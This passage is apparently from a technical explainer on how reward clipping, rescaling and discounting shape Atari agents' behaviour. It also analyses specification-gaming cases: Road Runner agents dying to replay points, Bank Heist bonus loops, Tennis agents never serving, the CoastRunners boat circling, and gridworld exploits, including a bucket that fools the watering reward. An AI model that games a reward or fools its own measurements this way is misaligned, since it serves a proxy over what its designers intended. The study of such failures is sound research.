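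Published scores fit this account. Pohlen and colleagues list an average of 30.0 for Rainbow and 17.6 for Ape-X DQN, a member of the DQN family that gathers experience from many copies of the game at once. Both agents had trained on clipped rewards, and both scored below random play, which averaged 35.2. An average human scored 161. Ape-X DQN's average is close to the 20 points that knocking down one pin per ball would earn.

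An agent trained with clipping can bowl better than this. A Double DQN trained with clipping averaged 68.1. In a frame that is neither a strike nor a spare, a ball that hits eight pins earns the same clipped reward as one that hits a single pin, so an agent may settle on either.

### Private Eye and the logarithm of the reward

In Private Eye, the player drives a detective's car around a city, looking for clues and stolen goods. Some rewards are very large. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) note that a DQN has no reason to choose actions that earn 25,000 points over actions that earn 10, since clipping reduces both rewards to 1. They found that clipping explained many of the cases in which their human player beat DQN.

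Their own agent, DQfD, replaces each reward $r$ with

$$r_{\text{agent}} = \operatorname{sign}(r)\,\log(1+|r|)$$

The sign keeps penalties negative, and the logarithm shrinks large rewards much more than small ones. With natural logarithms, a reward of 25,000 becomes 10.13 and a reward of 10 becomes 2.40. The agent can now distinguish the two rewards, and both are small enough for stable training.

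But the larger reward is now only about four times the smaller one, although it is worth 2,500 times as many points. Five 10-point rewards add up to 11.99 after the adjustment, more than the 10.13 for a single 25,000-point reward. Ignoring discounting, an agent that had to choose would get more adjusted reward by taking 50 points in five pieces than 25,000 in one.

The same thing can happen in Bowling. Suppose the game credits ordinary balls at once and a strike as a single reward after two more balls. A frame of four pins and then five, which leaves one pin standing, earns 1.61 + 1.79 = 3.40 on the logarithmic scale. A strike followed by those same two balls is worth 19 points, or 3.00 on that scale. The strike would have to be worth 29 points to match the first frame.

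DQfD averaged 40,908 points in Private Eye, compared with 15,807 for the best earlier deep reinforcement-learning agent. The improvement cannot all be due to the logarithm, because DQfD also learned from recordings of a human player, who scored over 70,000 in every recorded game. The program kept these recordings permanently in the replay memory and trained on them for 750,000 updates before the agent started playing. It also penalised the network unless the human's action had a value at least 0.8 above every other action's. The recordings gave the agent examples of large rewards that it would otherwise have had to find by itself.

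Hester and colleagues used the same logarithmic rewards for the comparison agent they trained without recordings, so their experiments measure the benefit of the recordings, not the logarithm. Rescaling also does not remove loopholes from a game's scoring. For example, DQfD outscored its human teacher in Road Runner, where agents typically exploit such a loophole.

### Pop-Art: rescaling the targets

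Van Hasselt and colleagues leave the rewards as they are and rescale the targets that the network learns to predict. They call the method Pop-Art, short for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". During training, the program keeps a running average μ of the targets and a running estimate σ of their spread. In place of each target $Y$, the network learns to predict

$$\tilde{Y} = \frac{Y-\mu}{\sigma}$$

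Multiplying the network's output by σ and adding μ turns it back into an estimate in points, so the network handles numbers of similar size in every game.

Rescaling causes its own problem when an unusually large reward arrives. Suppose that μ is 100, σ is 50, and the network's output for some action is 0.4. The estimate is then 0.4 × 50 + 100 = 120 points. If a huge reward raises μ to 200 and σ to 400, the same output gives an estimate of 360 points, even though there is no new evidence that the action is better, and every other estimate shifts too.

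Pop-Art prevents this by adjusting the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ of the network's last layer at the same moment:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}\,w, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}$$

In the example, the output changes from 0.4 to −0.2, and −0.2 × 400 + 200 is again 120. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested whether this step helps by training a small network to convert binary numbers below 1,024 into ordinary ones, with 65,535 inserted once in every thousand examples. When they rescaled the targets without adjusting the last layer, errors on the small numbers jumped after each large one, and full Pop-Art, which includes that adjustment, did much better.

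Pop-Art preserves the original objective, the discounted sum of actual points. Multiplying every estimate by the same positive number and adding the same constant doesn't change which action ranks highest. A 1,600-point ghost in Ms. Pac-Man again counts 64 times as much as a pellet, which the paper values at 25 points.

In Ms. Pac-Man, a Double DQN with reward clipping had no more reason to chase ghosts than pellets. With Pop-Art and no clipping, it learned to hunt ghosts, and its average score rose from 2,711 to 4,964. In Bowling, the average rose from 68.1 to 102.1. The agent must have been making some strikes or spares, because the highest possible score without them is 90.

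In Private Eye, the agent's average score rose only from 130 to 287, while a human scores about 69,600. The agent never reaches the reward of 25,000, so restoring that reward to its full size makes no difference. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scored 0 both with clipping and with Pop-Art.

The Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped one in 32 of 57 games, and the median difference was only 0.4 percentage points on the human scale. Scores in some games changed much more. Centipede's rose from about 5,400 to 49,000, while Star Gunner's fell from about 60,000 to 589.

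Time Pilot, an aerial shooting game, shows how an agent can lose points by pursuing larger rewards. The Pop-Art agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer and scored more in the long run (8,339 points against 4,870). Van Hasselt and colleagues partly attribute this to the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents short-sighted. Clipping had partly compensated for the discounting, so removing clipping alone lowered the score.

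Other experiments also gave mixed results. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, a single IMPALA network with Pop-Art reached a median of 101% of human level on the original rewards, while the version without Pop-Art almost completely failed. Pop-Art did slightly better with clipped rewards, reaching 110%. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested a different algorithm, A2C, on a small game called Catch. Pop-Art raised the score from almost 0 to 0.996 when the rewards were 1,000 times larger than usual, but when they were 1,000 times smaller, the agent stayed close to random play with or without it.

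### Compressing the total instead of each reward

The logarithm in DQfD distorts the objective because the program compresses each reward before adding the rewards together. Pohlen and colleagues add first and compress afterwards. Their agent belongs to the DQN family and trains on unclipped rewards, but its network stores values in a compressed form, using the function

$$h(z) = \operatorname{sign}(z)\left(\sqrt{|z|+1}-1\right) + 0.01\,z$$

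The new target is

$$h\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} h^{-1}\big(Q(s',a')\big)\right)$$

Here $h^{-1}$ reverses the compression. The program takes the network's estimate for the next state, converts it back into points, discounts it, adds the actual reward and compresses the result. Pohlen and colleagues call this the transformed Bellman operator.

Ignoring discounting, five rewards of 10 total 50, which $h$ compresses to 6.64. A single reward of 25,000 becomes 407. The larger total stays larger because $h$ always increases. Pohlen and colleagues prove that when a game involves no chance, the method leads to the same optimal policy as the original score.

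This guarantee fails in games with chance, because the average of compressed values differs from the compressed value of their average. Suppose one action earns 100 points for certain, and another earns 220 points or nothing with equal probability. The gamble averages 110 points. But $h(100)$ is 10.05, while the average of $h(220)$ and $h(0)$ is 8.03, so an agent trained this way would take the certain 100. The proof covers the deterministic games that the 2015 DQN played, but not games with sticky actions. For games with chance, Pohlen and colleagues prove only that the values converge, and only for discount factors below about 0.02. They used 0.999, which the proof doesn't cover, and left that gap to future work.

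Their full agent, Ape-X DQfD, combined this method with many parallel copies of the game and the recordings that Hester and colleagues had used. The table compares its scores with those of the other agents. The Double DQN scores come from van Hasselt and colleagues, and the rest come from Pohlen and colleagues, who report a slightly higher Private Eye score for DQfD than Hester and colleagues did.

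| Agent | Treatment of rewards | Bowling | Private Eye | Ms. Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double DQN | clipped | 68 | 130 | 2,711 |
| Double DQN with Pop-Art | targets rescaled | 102 | 287 | 4,964 |
| Rainbow | clipped | 30 | 4,234 | 5,380 |
| Ape-X DQN | clipped | 18 | 50 | 11,255 |
| DQfD | logarithm of each reward | 97 | 42,457 | 4,696 |
| Ape-X DQfD | total compressed | 216 | 100,747 | 12,857 |
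| Average human | none | 161 | 69,571 | 6,952 |

Ape-X DQfD scored far above the best recorded human game of 149 in Bowling, so it did more than copy human play. But the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the treatment of rewards. For example, Ape-X DQN clipped rewards and still scored more than twice as much as the Pop-Art agent in Ms. Pac-Man, probably because it trained on far more play.

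Pohlen and colleagues tested the parts separately on six games. Without the transformed operator, the agent still trained stably but scored significantly worse. Without the recordings, its scores collapsed in the games with sparse rewards, including Private Eye. Replacing the transformed operator with Pop-Art also lowered performance, perhaps because the recordings expose the network to large rewards from the start, before Pop-Art's running averages have adapted. Bowling was not among the six games, so the cause of the agent's high score there remains uncertain.

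### Rewards a minute away

Discounting also makes the training objective differ from the final score, as *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes, and it can have as large an effect as clipping.

At DQN's 15 decisions per second, a minute of play is 900 decisions. A reward one minute away keeps a weight of

$$0.99^{900} \approx 0.00012$$

or about 1/8,500. Even at its full size, a reward of 25,000 that is a minute away is therefore worth only about 2.9 points now. If an agent had to choose between that reward and 10 points immediately, it would take the 10 points. The large reward wins only if it is less than about 52 seconds away. Undoing the clipping in Private Eye is thus not enough to make an agent work towards distant rewards, even if it knows where they are.

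A designer can add smaller rewards along the way (reward shaping) or raise the discount factor. At 0.999, which Pohlen and colleagues chose, a reward one minute away keeps about 41% of its weight, so the 25,000 points are worth about 10,200 now.

They could not simply raise the discount factor, because 0.99 had been the highest value at which training was stable in all the games. As the discount factor approaches 1, two successive states with no reward between them have almost the same value. They also look almost the same on the screen, which strengthens the feedback between estimates and targets that the target network is meant to control.

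Pohlen and colleagues added a penalty for updates that change the estimate for the next state. Without it, their agent learned faster at first, but its performance later collapsed, and training often ended in numerical errors. A short horizon is partly a safeguard against such failures, which helps explain why researchers kept the discount factor at 0.99 for so long.

### Counting a lost life as the end

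Ending a training episode at each lost life, as the 2015 DQN did, makes an agent more cautious than the score warrants. Suppose a safe route is worth 2. Half the time, a risky jump leads to a state worth 3; otherwise, the agent loses a life and continues from a state worth 1.8. The jump is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 2.4, so the agent should jump. If losing a life ends the episode, the jump is worth only 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and the agent should take the safe route.

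Caution often helps, since a longer life usually means more points. Toromanoff and colleagues argue that removing the loss-of-life signal also has a drawback. In some games the player must press a particular button to continue after losing a life, and an agent that has not yet learned this can fill its replay memory with useless records of waiting.

Caution seems to hurt in Montezuma's Revenge, where progress requires dangerous jumps. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* reports tests of A3C, an algorithm that learns a policy directly and is not a DQN, with an exploration bonus added. After 200 million frames with sticky actions, the agent averaged 142.5 points when each lost life ended the episode and 1,127 when the episode lasted until the game ended. Its best scores were 500 and 3,600, respectively.

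The paper calls this finding anecdotal and reports the same score, 273.70, for both agents in the deterministic version of the game. Two separately trained agents are unlikely to score exactly the same, so this may be a copying error. The size of the effect is therefore doubtful, but its direction is what the calculation above would suggest for a game in which an agent has to risk its lives to make progress.

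## Road Runner, Bank Heist and Tennis: scoring without playing the game as intended

Clipping rewards weak play in Bowling. In other Atari games, agents learn to score in ways that have little to do with the object of the game, and clipping is at most part of the reason. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) lists eight games under the heading "score exploit": Beam Rider, Kangaroo, Krull, Kung-Fu Master, Road Runner, Seaquest, Tutankham and Up n Down. The label means that an agent maximises the score without achieving the game's stated objective. The paper calls such play optimal as far as the ALE is concerned but "uninteresting to humans".

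Anyone who watches an agent play can see whether it achieves the game's objective. It is harder to tell whether the agent maximises the score, since there may be a better strategy it never found. In Kangaroo and Krull, for instance, people have scored far more than the agents. If an agent has found the best way to score and it is not what the designer wanted, the designer has to change the reward. But the reward may be fine if the agent is stuck on a mediocre strategy, in which case the agent needs to learn more.

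### Losing a life in Road Runner

In Road Runner, the player steers a bird through the desert while Wile E. Coyote chases it. According to the *Road Runner* page in the documentation for Gym, a library of test environments, the goal is to outrun the coyote and avoid hazards such as trucks, land mines and falling rocks. The player starts with three lives and earns points by eating seeds.

In a Road Runner example from Krakovna and colleagues' collection of specification-gaming cases, as quoted in *How AI Agents Cheat*, an agent gives up a life just before the end of Level 1 "to avoid losing in level 2", which lets it replay part of Level 1 and collect the points there again. The quoted line does not include the learning algorithm, but Hester and colleagues, who work with the DQN family, also report that agents in Road Runner typically reach superhuman scores through an exploit that "differs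 greatly from human play".

The agents' scores are high. Van Hasselt and colleagues started their agents from 100 positions taken from a human expert's games, so that they could not rely on a memorised opening, and let them play for up to 30 minutes from each. Double DQN averaged 43,884 points, DQN 9,264 and the human 6,878. Hester and colleagues' human player did better, but that player's best score, 20,200, was still less than half of Double DQN's average.

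Human examples made little difference to the agent's eventual score in Road Runner. DQfD, an agent that learns from recordings, was given five human games, about six minutes of play in all. It outscored a similar agent without recordings for the first 36 million steps. After that the two were level, with best averages of 50,200 for DQfD and 51,688 for the other agent. A network that only imitated the recordings averaged 8,795. Most likely, DQfD began by playing roughly like the human player and then found the same exploit as the other agent, which earned more points than playing as the human did.

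Whether dying can benefit the agent depends on how the researchers define an episode. The 2015 DQN was trained with each lost life ending an episode. For an agent trained this way, seeds collected after dying add nothing to the value of dying, so at the end of Level 1 it should prefer any route that leads to even one more seed. If an episode instead lasts until the game is over, the training target for the fatal move includes the estimated value of the next state, where the agent is back among the seeds of Level 1.

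Van Hasselt and colleagues followed the 2015 procedure closely, so Double DQN's 43,884 points are weak evidence that it used this particular exploit. Road Runner may have more than one exploit, or Double DQN may just have been good at collecting seeds.

In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, DQN averaged 24,933 points when a lost life ended the episode and 31,614 when it did not, as expected if it was using the exploit. But the average for A3C, which learns a policy directly, fell from 41,059 to 36,934. Also, only the runs that continued after a lost life used sticky actions. The comparison therefore does not settle how these agents were scoring, but it shows that high scores in Road Runner do not depend on repeating an exact sequence of button presses.

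Discounting makes the exploit more attractive when training continues after a death. Suppose each life lasts about a minute and the agent has two left in reserve. If it dies early, the game ends sooner, and the agent loses the points it would have earned at the end, about two minutes away. At a discount factor of 0.99, points that distant have almost no weight, so losing a spare life barely reduces the discounted reward, even though the final score drops by everything the agent would have earned in the extra time.

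### Repeated bonuses in Bank Heist and Kangaroo

Toromanoff and colleagues found a different kind of repetition in Rainbow and Rainbow-IQN. In some games, the agent quickly discovered a loop that repeatedly gave small rewards and spent the rest of training there. Their main example is Bank Heist, in which the player drives a getaway car and robs banks. Bonuses reappear when the player changes level, and the agent learned to take the same bonus repeatedly until the game timed out. It never reached a good score. The researchers saw very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham.

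A simple calculation shows why an agent might stay in such a loop even if it knew about something better. Suppose the loop pays a clipped reward of 1 every 20 decisions, or about every 1.3 seconds, and the next payment is 20 decisions away. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loop is worth

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} 0.99^{20k} = \frac{0.99^{20}}{1-0.99^{20}} \approx 4.5$$

Now suppose that finishing the level takes 200 decisions, about 13 seconds, and earns a large bonus. Clipping reduces the bonus to 1, and the delay reduces its present value to

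$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

The loop is worth about 33 times as much as the bonus. Without reward clipping, the bonus would have to be about 33 times as large as a single reward from the loop to match the loop's total.

This comparison slightly understates the value of finishing a level, which also opens the next level and its rewards. But those rewards are at least 200 decisions away too. Leaving the loop would be worthwhile only if the agent then earned a clipped reward about every three decisions, which is nearly seven times as often as in the loop and more often than most games allow.

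With a discount factor of 0.999, the loop is worth about 49, but a reward 200 decisions away keeps 82% of its weight. To match that, the next level would only have to give a reward every 16 or 17 decisions, slightly more often than the loop does. Most of the loop's advantage in this example comes from the short horizon, so the agent might still circle if a designer replaced only the clipping.

The example assumes the agent has accurate values for both options. An agent that has never finished the level has no record of the bonus, so its estimate of the value of leaving the loop could be anything. The calculation therefore shows that a loop can be the best policy under the designed reward, but not that the loop in Bank Heist was the best policy.

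Human scores show roughly how much the agents missed. The table compares the best average scores Hester and colleagues report for their agents with their human player's best score and with the world records listed by Toromanoff and colleagues.

| Game | DQfD | Similar agent without recordings | Best recorded human game | World record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road Runner | 50,200 | 51,688 | 20,200 | 2,038,100 |
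| Bank Heist | 1,280 | 1,241 | 7,465 | 82,058 |
| Kangaroo | 14,682 | 13,567 | 36,300 | 1,424,600 |
| Krull | 9,825 | 10,344 | 13,730 | 104,100 |

The recorded human games lasted at most 20 minutes, so the player's higher scores in Bank Heist, Kangaroo and Krull did not come from playing for hours. The world records have no such limit. Hester and colleagues do not say whether their agents got stuck in loops. Both agents used a discount factor of 0.99 and trained on the logarithm of each reward instead of a clipped reward, but still fell well short of the human in these three games.

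### Tennis without serving

Toromanoff and colleagues explain that random play in Tennis earns far more negative reward than positive, so agents effectively learn to do nothing, not even serve. Without a serve, nobody loses a point, so the score stays at 0 until a time limit ends the game.

A score of 0 in Tennis is surprisingly good by the usual standard, which rates random play at 0% and the human tester at 100%. Van Hasselt and colleagues list average scores of −23.8 for random play and −8.9 for the tester, so an agent that never served would score 0 and rate about 160%. The 2015 DQN averaged −2.5, or 143%. An agent could therefore have beaten DQN and passed the 75% threshold for "human-level" play without hitting the ball.

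The Q-learning update naturally leads to this behaviour. Suppose that the reward is 1 for winning a rally and −1 for losing one, and that a beginner wins one rally in ten. Each serve then brings an average reward of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, before discounting. Waiting brings 0, so the agent learns to wait, because it takes the action with the higher estimated value. Serving becomes the better choice only when the agent wins more than half of its rallies, but it needs to play rallies to get that good. Random actions occasionally serve the ball, so the agent still gains some experience, but far less than if it served every time.

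In Pitfall!, agents also learn to do nothing. In both games, the agent learns from early penalties to avoid the situations where it could learn to earn points.

Toromanoff and colleagues mention this behaviour while arguing against time limits on games, since agents learned to do nothing even with a limit. They instead end a game after five minutes without reward. This saves computing time when an agent doesn't serve or a software fault freezes the game, but it doesn't encourage serving, because stopping the game at 0 carries no penalty.

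### Comparing an agent with the best possible policy

An agent can end up somewhere undesirable because the reward makes it the best place to go or because the agent has not found anywhere better. In each of these games, the agent's behaviour looks like the result of a bad reward, but it could also have the second cause. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a paper about a teaching tool, shows both cases in a world small enough to calculate the best policy exactly.

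The world is a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and should reach a goal in the bottom right. Two squares contain pits. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, for a reward of 10, or falls into a pit, normally for a reward of −10. Each step that doesn't end the episode gives a reward of −0.1. Students can edit the rewards and see what happens. The agent uses ordinary Q-learning with a table of values, not a neural network, and a discount factor of 0.95.

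The shortest route to the goal takes eight steps, and the shortest route to a pit takes four. From the start, the two routes are worth

$$V_{\text{goal}} = -0.1\sum_{k=0}^{6}0.95^k + 0.95^7 \times 10 \approx 6.38$$

$$V_{\text{pit}} = -0.1\sum_{k=0}^{2}0.95^k + 0.95^3 R_{\text{pit}} \approx -0.285 + 0.857\,R_{\text{pit}}$$

The two values are equal when the pit is worth 7.774. The best policy goes to the goal if the pit is worth less than that, and to a pit if it is worth more.

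Jueng first set the value of a pit to +5. In all ten training runs, the agent learned to go to a pit, although that route is worth only 4.0 and the route to the goal 6.38. The pit is closer to the start and ends the episode, so the agent rarely reaches the goal, and the goal's higher value hardly ever spreads back to the early squares. The agent has failed to maximise the reward it was given. Jueng calls this an exploration failure and admits to first misreading it as reward hacking.

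With a pit worth +20, the agent again went to a pit in all ten runs. This time no policy does better than the route to the pit, which is worth 16.86. The agent has learned the task as specified, and more exploration would only confirm its choice.

The test is to compare the agent's behaviour with the best policy for the same reward. If the best policy also fails to achieve the intended goal, the reward is at fault. If it achieves the goal, the agent needs better training. The agent's behaviour alone is not enough to tell these cases apart, since the paths in Jueng's two experiments look the same.

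Discounting matters for Atari because the best policy under the training objective may not be the one with the highest score. If a pit is worth 9, its discounted value is about 7.43, so the best policy goes to the pit. But the undiscounted rewards, added up like a game score, total 8.7 for the pit and 9.3 for the goal. Without discounting, the value above which the pit is the better choice rises from 7.774 to 9.6. For any pit worth between those two amounts, the goal gives the higher total, but the discount factor makes the agent prefer the pit.

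So researchers have to compare an Atari exploit with the best possible play under both the game's score and the training reward, which is clipped and discounted. If the exploit is the best play by the score, that points to a fault in the game's scoring. If it is best only by the training reward, the fault is in the researchers' clipping or discounting. If better play exists by both measures, the agent has not learned enough.

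### Which Atari exploits come from the reward

Jueng calculated the best policy for 25 squares, but nobody can do that for a whole Atari game. Still, if a person or another agent gets a better result than an exploit, the exploit was not the best policy, at least by the measure on which that result is better. The lack of a better result is much weaker evidence that the exploit was the best policy, because there may be a better one that nobody has found.

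The evidence is clearest in Tennis. Double DQN averaged a score of 11.0 from human starts, using the same reward clipping and discount factor as DQN. Under either measure, an agent that wins more points than it loses can expect more reward from playing than from refusing to serve, so the agents that stood still had failed to learn how to win.

A second result suggests that exploration was part of the difficulty. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested a tuned Double DQN, which took 1% random actions late in training instead of 10%. Their changes raised scores overall, but the average in Tennis fell from 11.0 to about −8, and they suspected that reduced exploration was the cause. The result shows that a method can succeed or fail at Tennis without any change to the reward, though it isn't an example of avoiding the serve, because the tuned agent was evidently playing and losing.

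Even so, the reward affects how a weak agent fails. A penalty for delaying the serve would make it play and lose instead of standing still, and the extra practice might help it improve. The penalty would only aid learning, because winning is already the best policy without it.

The human scored 7,465 points in Bank Heist, so the agents had not found the best way to score. The 2016 table likewise lists the game as hard to explore, not as a score exploit. The game's scoring is therefore not the main problem. It is less clear whether the researchers' adjustments or the learning is at fault, because the loop calculation shows that a short horizon could make circling the best policy even for an agent that knew the whole game.

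DQfD provides indirect evidence on this point. Its replay memory always contained seven human games of Bank Heist, including the one that scored 7,465, so it had records of better play from the beginning. It still averaged only 1,280 points, about the same as the agent without recordings. If the agents' only problem had been that they never came across better play, the recordings should have helped more. But seven games are very little data to train a network on, and the worst of them scored only 900, so DQfD may have been unable to copy the 7,465-point game.

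The bonus for unfamiliar screens did not help in Bank Heist either. With sticky actions, A3C averaged 1,072 points without the bonus and 992 with it. But in Kangaroo, the bonus raised A3C's average from 47 points, which is no better than random play, to 5,476. Exploration was therefore an obstacle in Kangaroo, at least for A3C, although even the higher score is far below the human's 36,300.

Two experiments could separate these explanations for Bank Heist. The first would raise only the discount factor. If the agent then left the loop, the short horizon had been keeping it there. The second would start some training games on later levels, so that the agent learned their value. If it still returned to the loop when it started on the first level, inexperience with later levels could not be the whole explanation.

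Kangaroo and Krull do not fit the literal definition of a score exploit, though the 2016 table labels them that way. The definition requires a policy that maximises the score, and the human player outscored the agents in both games. Tutankham is also doubtful, since from human starts DQN averaged 32 points and Double DQN 64, while the human scored 138. Toromanoff and colleagues call these loops "sub-optimal", which seems more accurate. Some loops may still be optimal under the clipped and discounted reward, but then the fault would lie in the researchers' adjustments, because better play earns more points in the games themselves.

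Road Runner is the best candidate for a real fault in the reward, because the agents scored more than twice as much as the recorded human player. Their scores were far below the world record of 2,038,100, but that does not show that the exploit is a poor strategy, because the record-holder may have played for hours and may have used the same exploit. Double DQN would need roughly 10,000 points a minute to reach its scores in a five-minute test, and at that rate a player would match the record in under three and a half hours.

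The collection's phrase "to avoid losing in level 2" suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the agent may avoid Level 2 only because it is bad at it. If it usually dies before getting there, it has little chance to improve, much like the agent that never serves in Tennis. Training some games from the start of Level 2 would test this. If the agent became good at Level 2 and then carried on from Level 1 without dying, it would have had the same problem as Jueng's agent with the pit worth +5. If it still died at the end of Level 1, it would be responding to a reward that makes replaying worthwhile.

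In Road Runner, a designer could reward the agent for collecting each seed in Level 1 only once per game. Replaying the level would then earn nothing, and the agent would have to move on to the next level to score. The change would also penalise an agent that died by accident, since it would have no reward to guide it back through the stretch it had already cleared.

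## CoastRunners: a racing agent that circles instead of finishing

In Road Runner, it is uncertain whether the agents' exploit is the best way to score. There is less doubt in CoastRunners, a boat-racing web game. In 2016, the AI company OpenAI trained an agent that scored more by circling in a lagoon than it could have by finishing the race normally. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who worked there, described the agent in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016).

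### Three targets in a lagoon

Most people think the goal of CoastRunners is to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing. This was a natural assumption, since a person who drives the course hits targets on the way.

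The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

The human players were presumably trying to win the race, so beating their score proves little. It matters more that the agent scored higher than is possible by completing the course normally. Finishing normally is therefore not the best policy for this score, and more training would not have led the agent back to it. A boat that circled for a while and then finished might have scored even more, but OpenAI does not discuss this. The CoastRunners loop scores more than a normal finish even without discounting, whereas a loop in Bank Heist may look attractive only because of discounting.

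The experiment ran on Universe, OpenAI's software for training and measuring agents. The post calls the learner "an RL agent" without naming the algorithm, so there is no basis for calling it a DQN. In retelling the story, Dharna and colleagues describe CoastRunners as an Atari game and place it in the ALE, but the original post is the better authority. Readers who picture an Atari experiment may assume that the researchers clipped rewards or ended episodes when a life was lost, but nothing in the post suggests that they did.

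Dharna and colleagues add that the agent would probably not have circled if the targets had been elsewhere or the track had no lagoon. A designer who read only the scoring rule could therefore easily miss the problem. Suppose the normal course has 30 targets and takes 90 seconds, or one hit every three seconds. A circle with three targets earns points faster if it takes less than nine seconds. If finishing also ends the game, even an 18-second circle eventually scores more, because the agent reaches 30 hits after three minutes and can keep going.

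### OpenAI's suggested remedies

Besides more careful reward design, Clark and Amodei suggested three directions for research. One was to have the agent imitate human demonstrations. Most people would try to finish the course, so an imitator would too. Demonstrations offer much less protection if the agent also trains on the faulty score, as DQfD's results in Road Runner suggest. An agent that only imitates avoids that problem, but it cannot learn to race better than its demonstrators.

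Another suggestion was human feedback, in which people rate the agent's episodes or share control with it. Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount might have prevented the circling. They had not tested this, but it is plausible because anyone who watched the boat for half a minute could see the fault.

They also proposed training on many similar games and inferring a "common sense" reward for a new one. Since racing games are typically about finishing, the inferred reward might favour finishing regardless of how this game awards points. But they noted that an agent trained on games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly treat leaving the road as unimportant in a game with higher stakes. They also noted that if a neural network infers the reward, it may be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that a network badly misjudges. The network could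 then assign high reward to situations that match no sensible goal, and an agent could exploit those as it exploited the lagoon.

### A boat race on eight squares

CoastRunners is too complicated for anyone to calculate its best policy. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a much simpler version. A *gridworld* is a board of squares on which the agent moves one square at a time. Their boat race has a track of eight squares around a central wall, with another wall around the outside:

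| start | → | corner |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| **↑** | **wall** | **↓** |
| **corner** | **←** | **corner** |

The agent can move up, down, left or right. In the published code, DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, the agent loses 1 point for every move and gains 3 for entering an arrow square in the direction of its arrow. An episode lasts 100 moves. The designers want the agent to drive clockwise laps.

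A lap takes eight moves and passes four arrows, so it earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points. The agent can also step onto one arrow, step back, and repeat. Each pair of moves earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, so eight moves again earn 4. Both policies earn 50 points over a full episode. Their rewards also arrive in the same order (+2, −1, +2, −1 and so on), so their returns are equal under any discount factor. According to a comment in the code, "other solutions get the same reward".

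The gridworld is therefore a milder case than CoastRunners, where circling scores higher than finishing. In the gridworld, stepping back and forth earns only as much reward as doing laps.

Besides the reward, Leike and colleagues gave each of their worlds a *performance function*, which the agent never sees. DeepMind (2017) describes it as measuring "what we actually want the agent to do". In the boat race, performance rises by 1 for each clockwise move and falls by 1 for each anticlockwise move. Completing laps scores 100 over an episode, and stepping back and forth scores 0. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) uses the same race, and the exploit again scores 0 on the performance function.

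When a test world has a hidden measure of what its designers want, researchers can detect an exploit automatically, whereas in an Atari game somebody has to watch the agent play. Outside such test worlds, designers rarely have a formula for what they want, and if they had one, they could use it as the reward.

### Why the reward permits the loop

Leike and colleagues point out that the boat-race reward is not "potential shaped", a term that comes from a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. A designer who uses this kind of reward assigns a number Φ, the potential, to each state. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent receives an extra reward of

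$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Without discounting, this is the change in potential. An agent that leaves a state and returns to it gains no bonus overall, whatever route it takes, so stepping onto an arrow and back would earn nothing.

In the boat race, a full lap also returns the agent to the square where it started, so a potential that depended only on the agent's square would give no bonus for laps either. The potential has to count total progress, so that the start of the second lap has a higher potential than the start of the first. Rewarding the change in total progress gives +1 for a clockwise move and −1 for an anticlockwise one, which is the same as the hidden performance function.

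A smaller fix would also work here. If the agent lost the 3 points it earned by entering an arrow square whenever it left that square backwards, it would lose 2 points each time it stepped on and off, but still earn 4 for a lap. The equivalent fix in CoastRunners would be to reward distance covered along the course and deduct points for distance lost.

### How Rainbow and A2C behaved

Leike and colleagues trained two agents on each world: Rainbow, from the DQN family, and A2C, which learns a policy directly. Both agents used small networks of two 100-unit layers, had a discount factor of 0.99, and trained for a million moves. The researchers ran each agent 20 times and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, because A2C in particular was unstable.

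In the boat race, both agents learned to earn a high reward by going back and forth instead of completing laps, so they scored poorly on the hidden measure. Leike and colleagues write that getting agents to maximise even the visible reward took considerable tuning. They do not blame the tuning for the poor hidden scores, since neither algorithm has a mechanism for pursuing a goal that is missing from its reward.

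The agents never drove laps, although laps earn just as much. The layout probably explains why Rainbow didn't. At a corner, the best move is always clockwise, onto the next arrow. On an arrow square, going on and going back have exactly the same value, so the agent's choice depends on small errors in its estimates. The agent drives laps only if those errors favour going on at all four arrows. If they favour going back at even one, the agent gets stuck there. If the errors are independent at each arrow and equally likely to go either way, the chance of laps is 1 in 16. So even when the right and wrong behaviours earn the same reward, an agent can end up with the wrong one most of the time.

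### Tomatoes and a bucket

Another of the worlds, tomato watering, has a fault in what the agent observes. The agent waters tomato plants by walking onto their squares, and each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward depends on how many plants *look* watered. When the agent stands on one particular square, a bucket covers its head and it sees every plant as watered, although the plants have not changed. The hidden measure counts the plants that really are watered.

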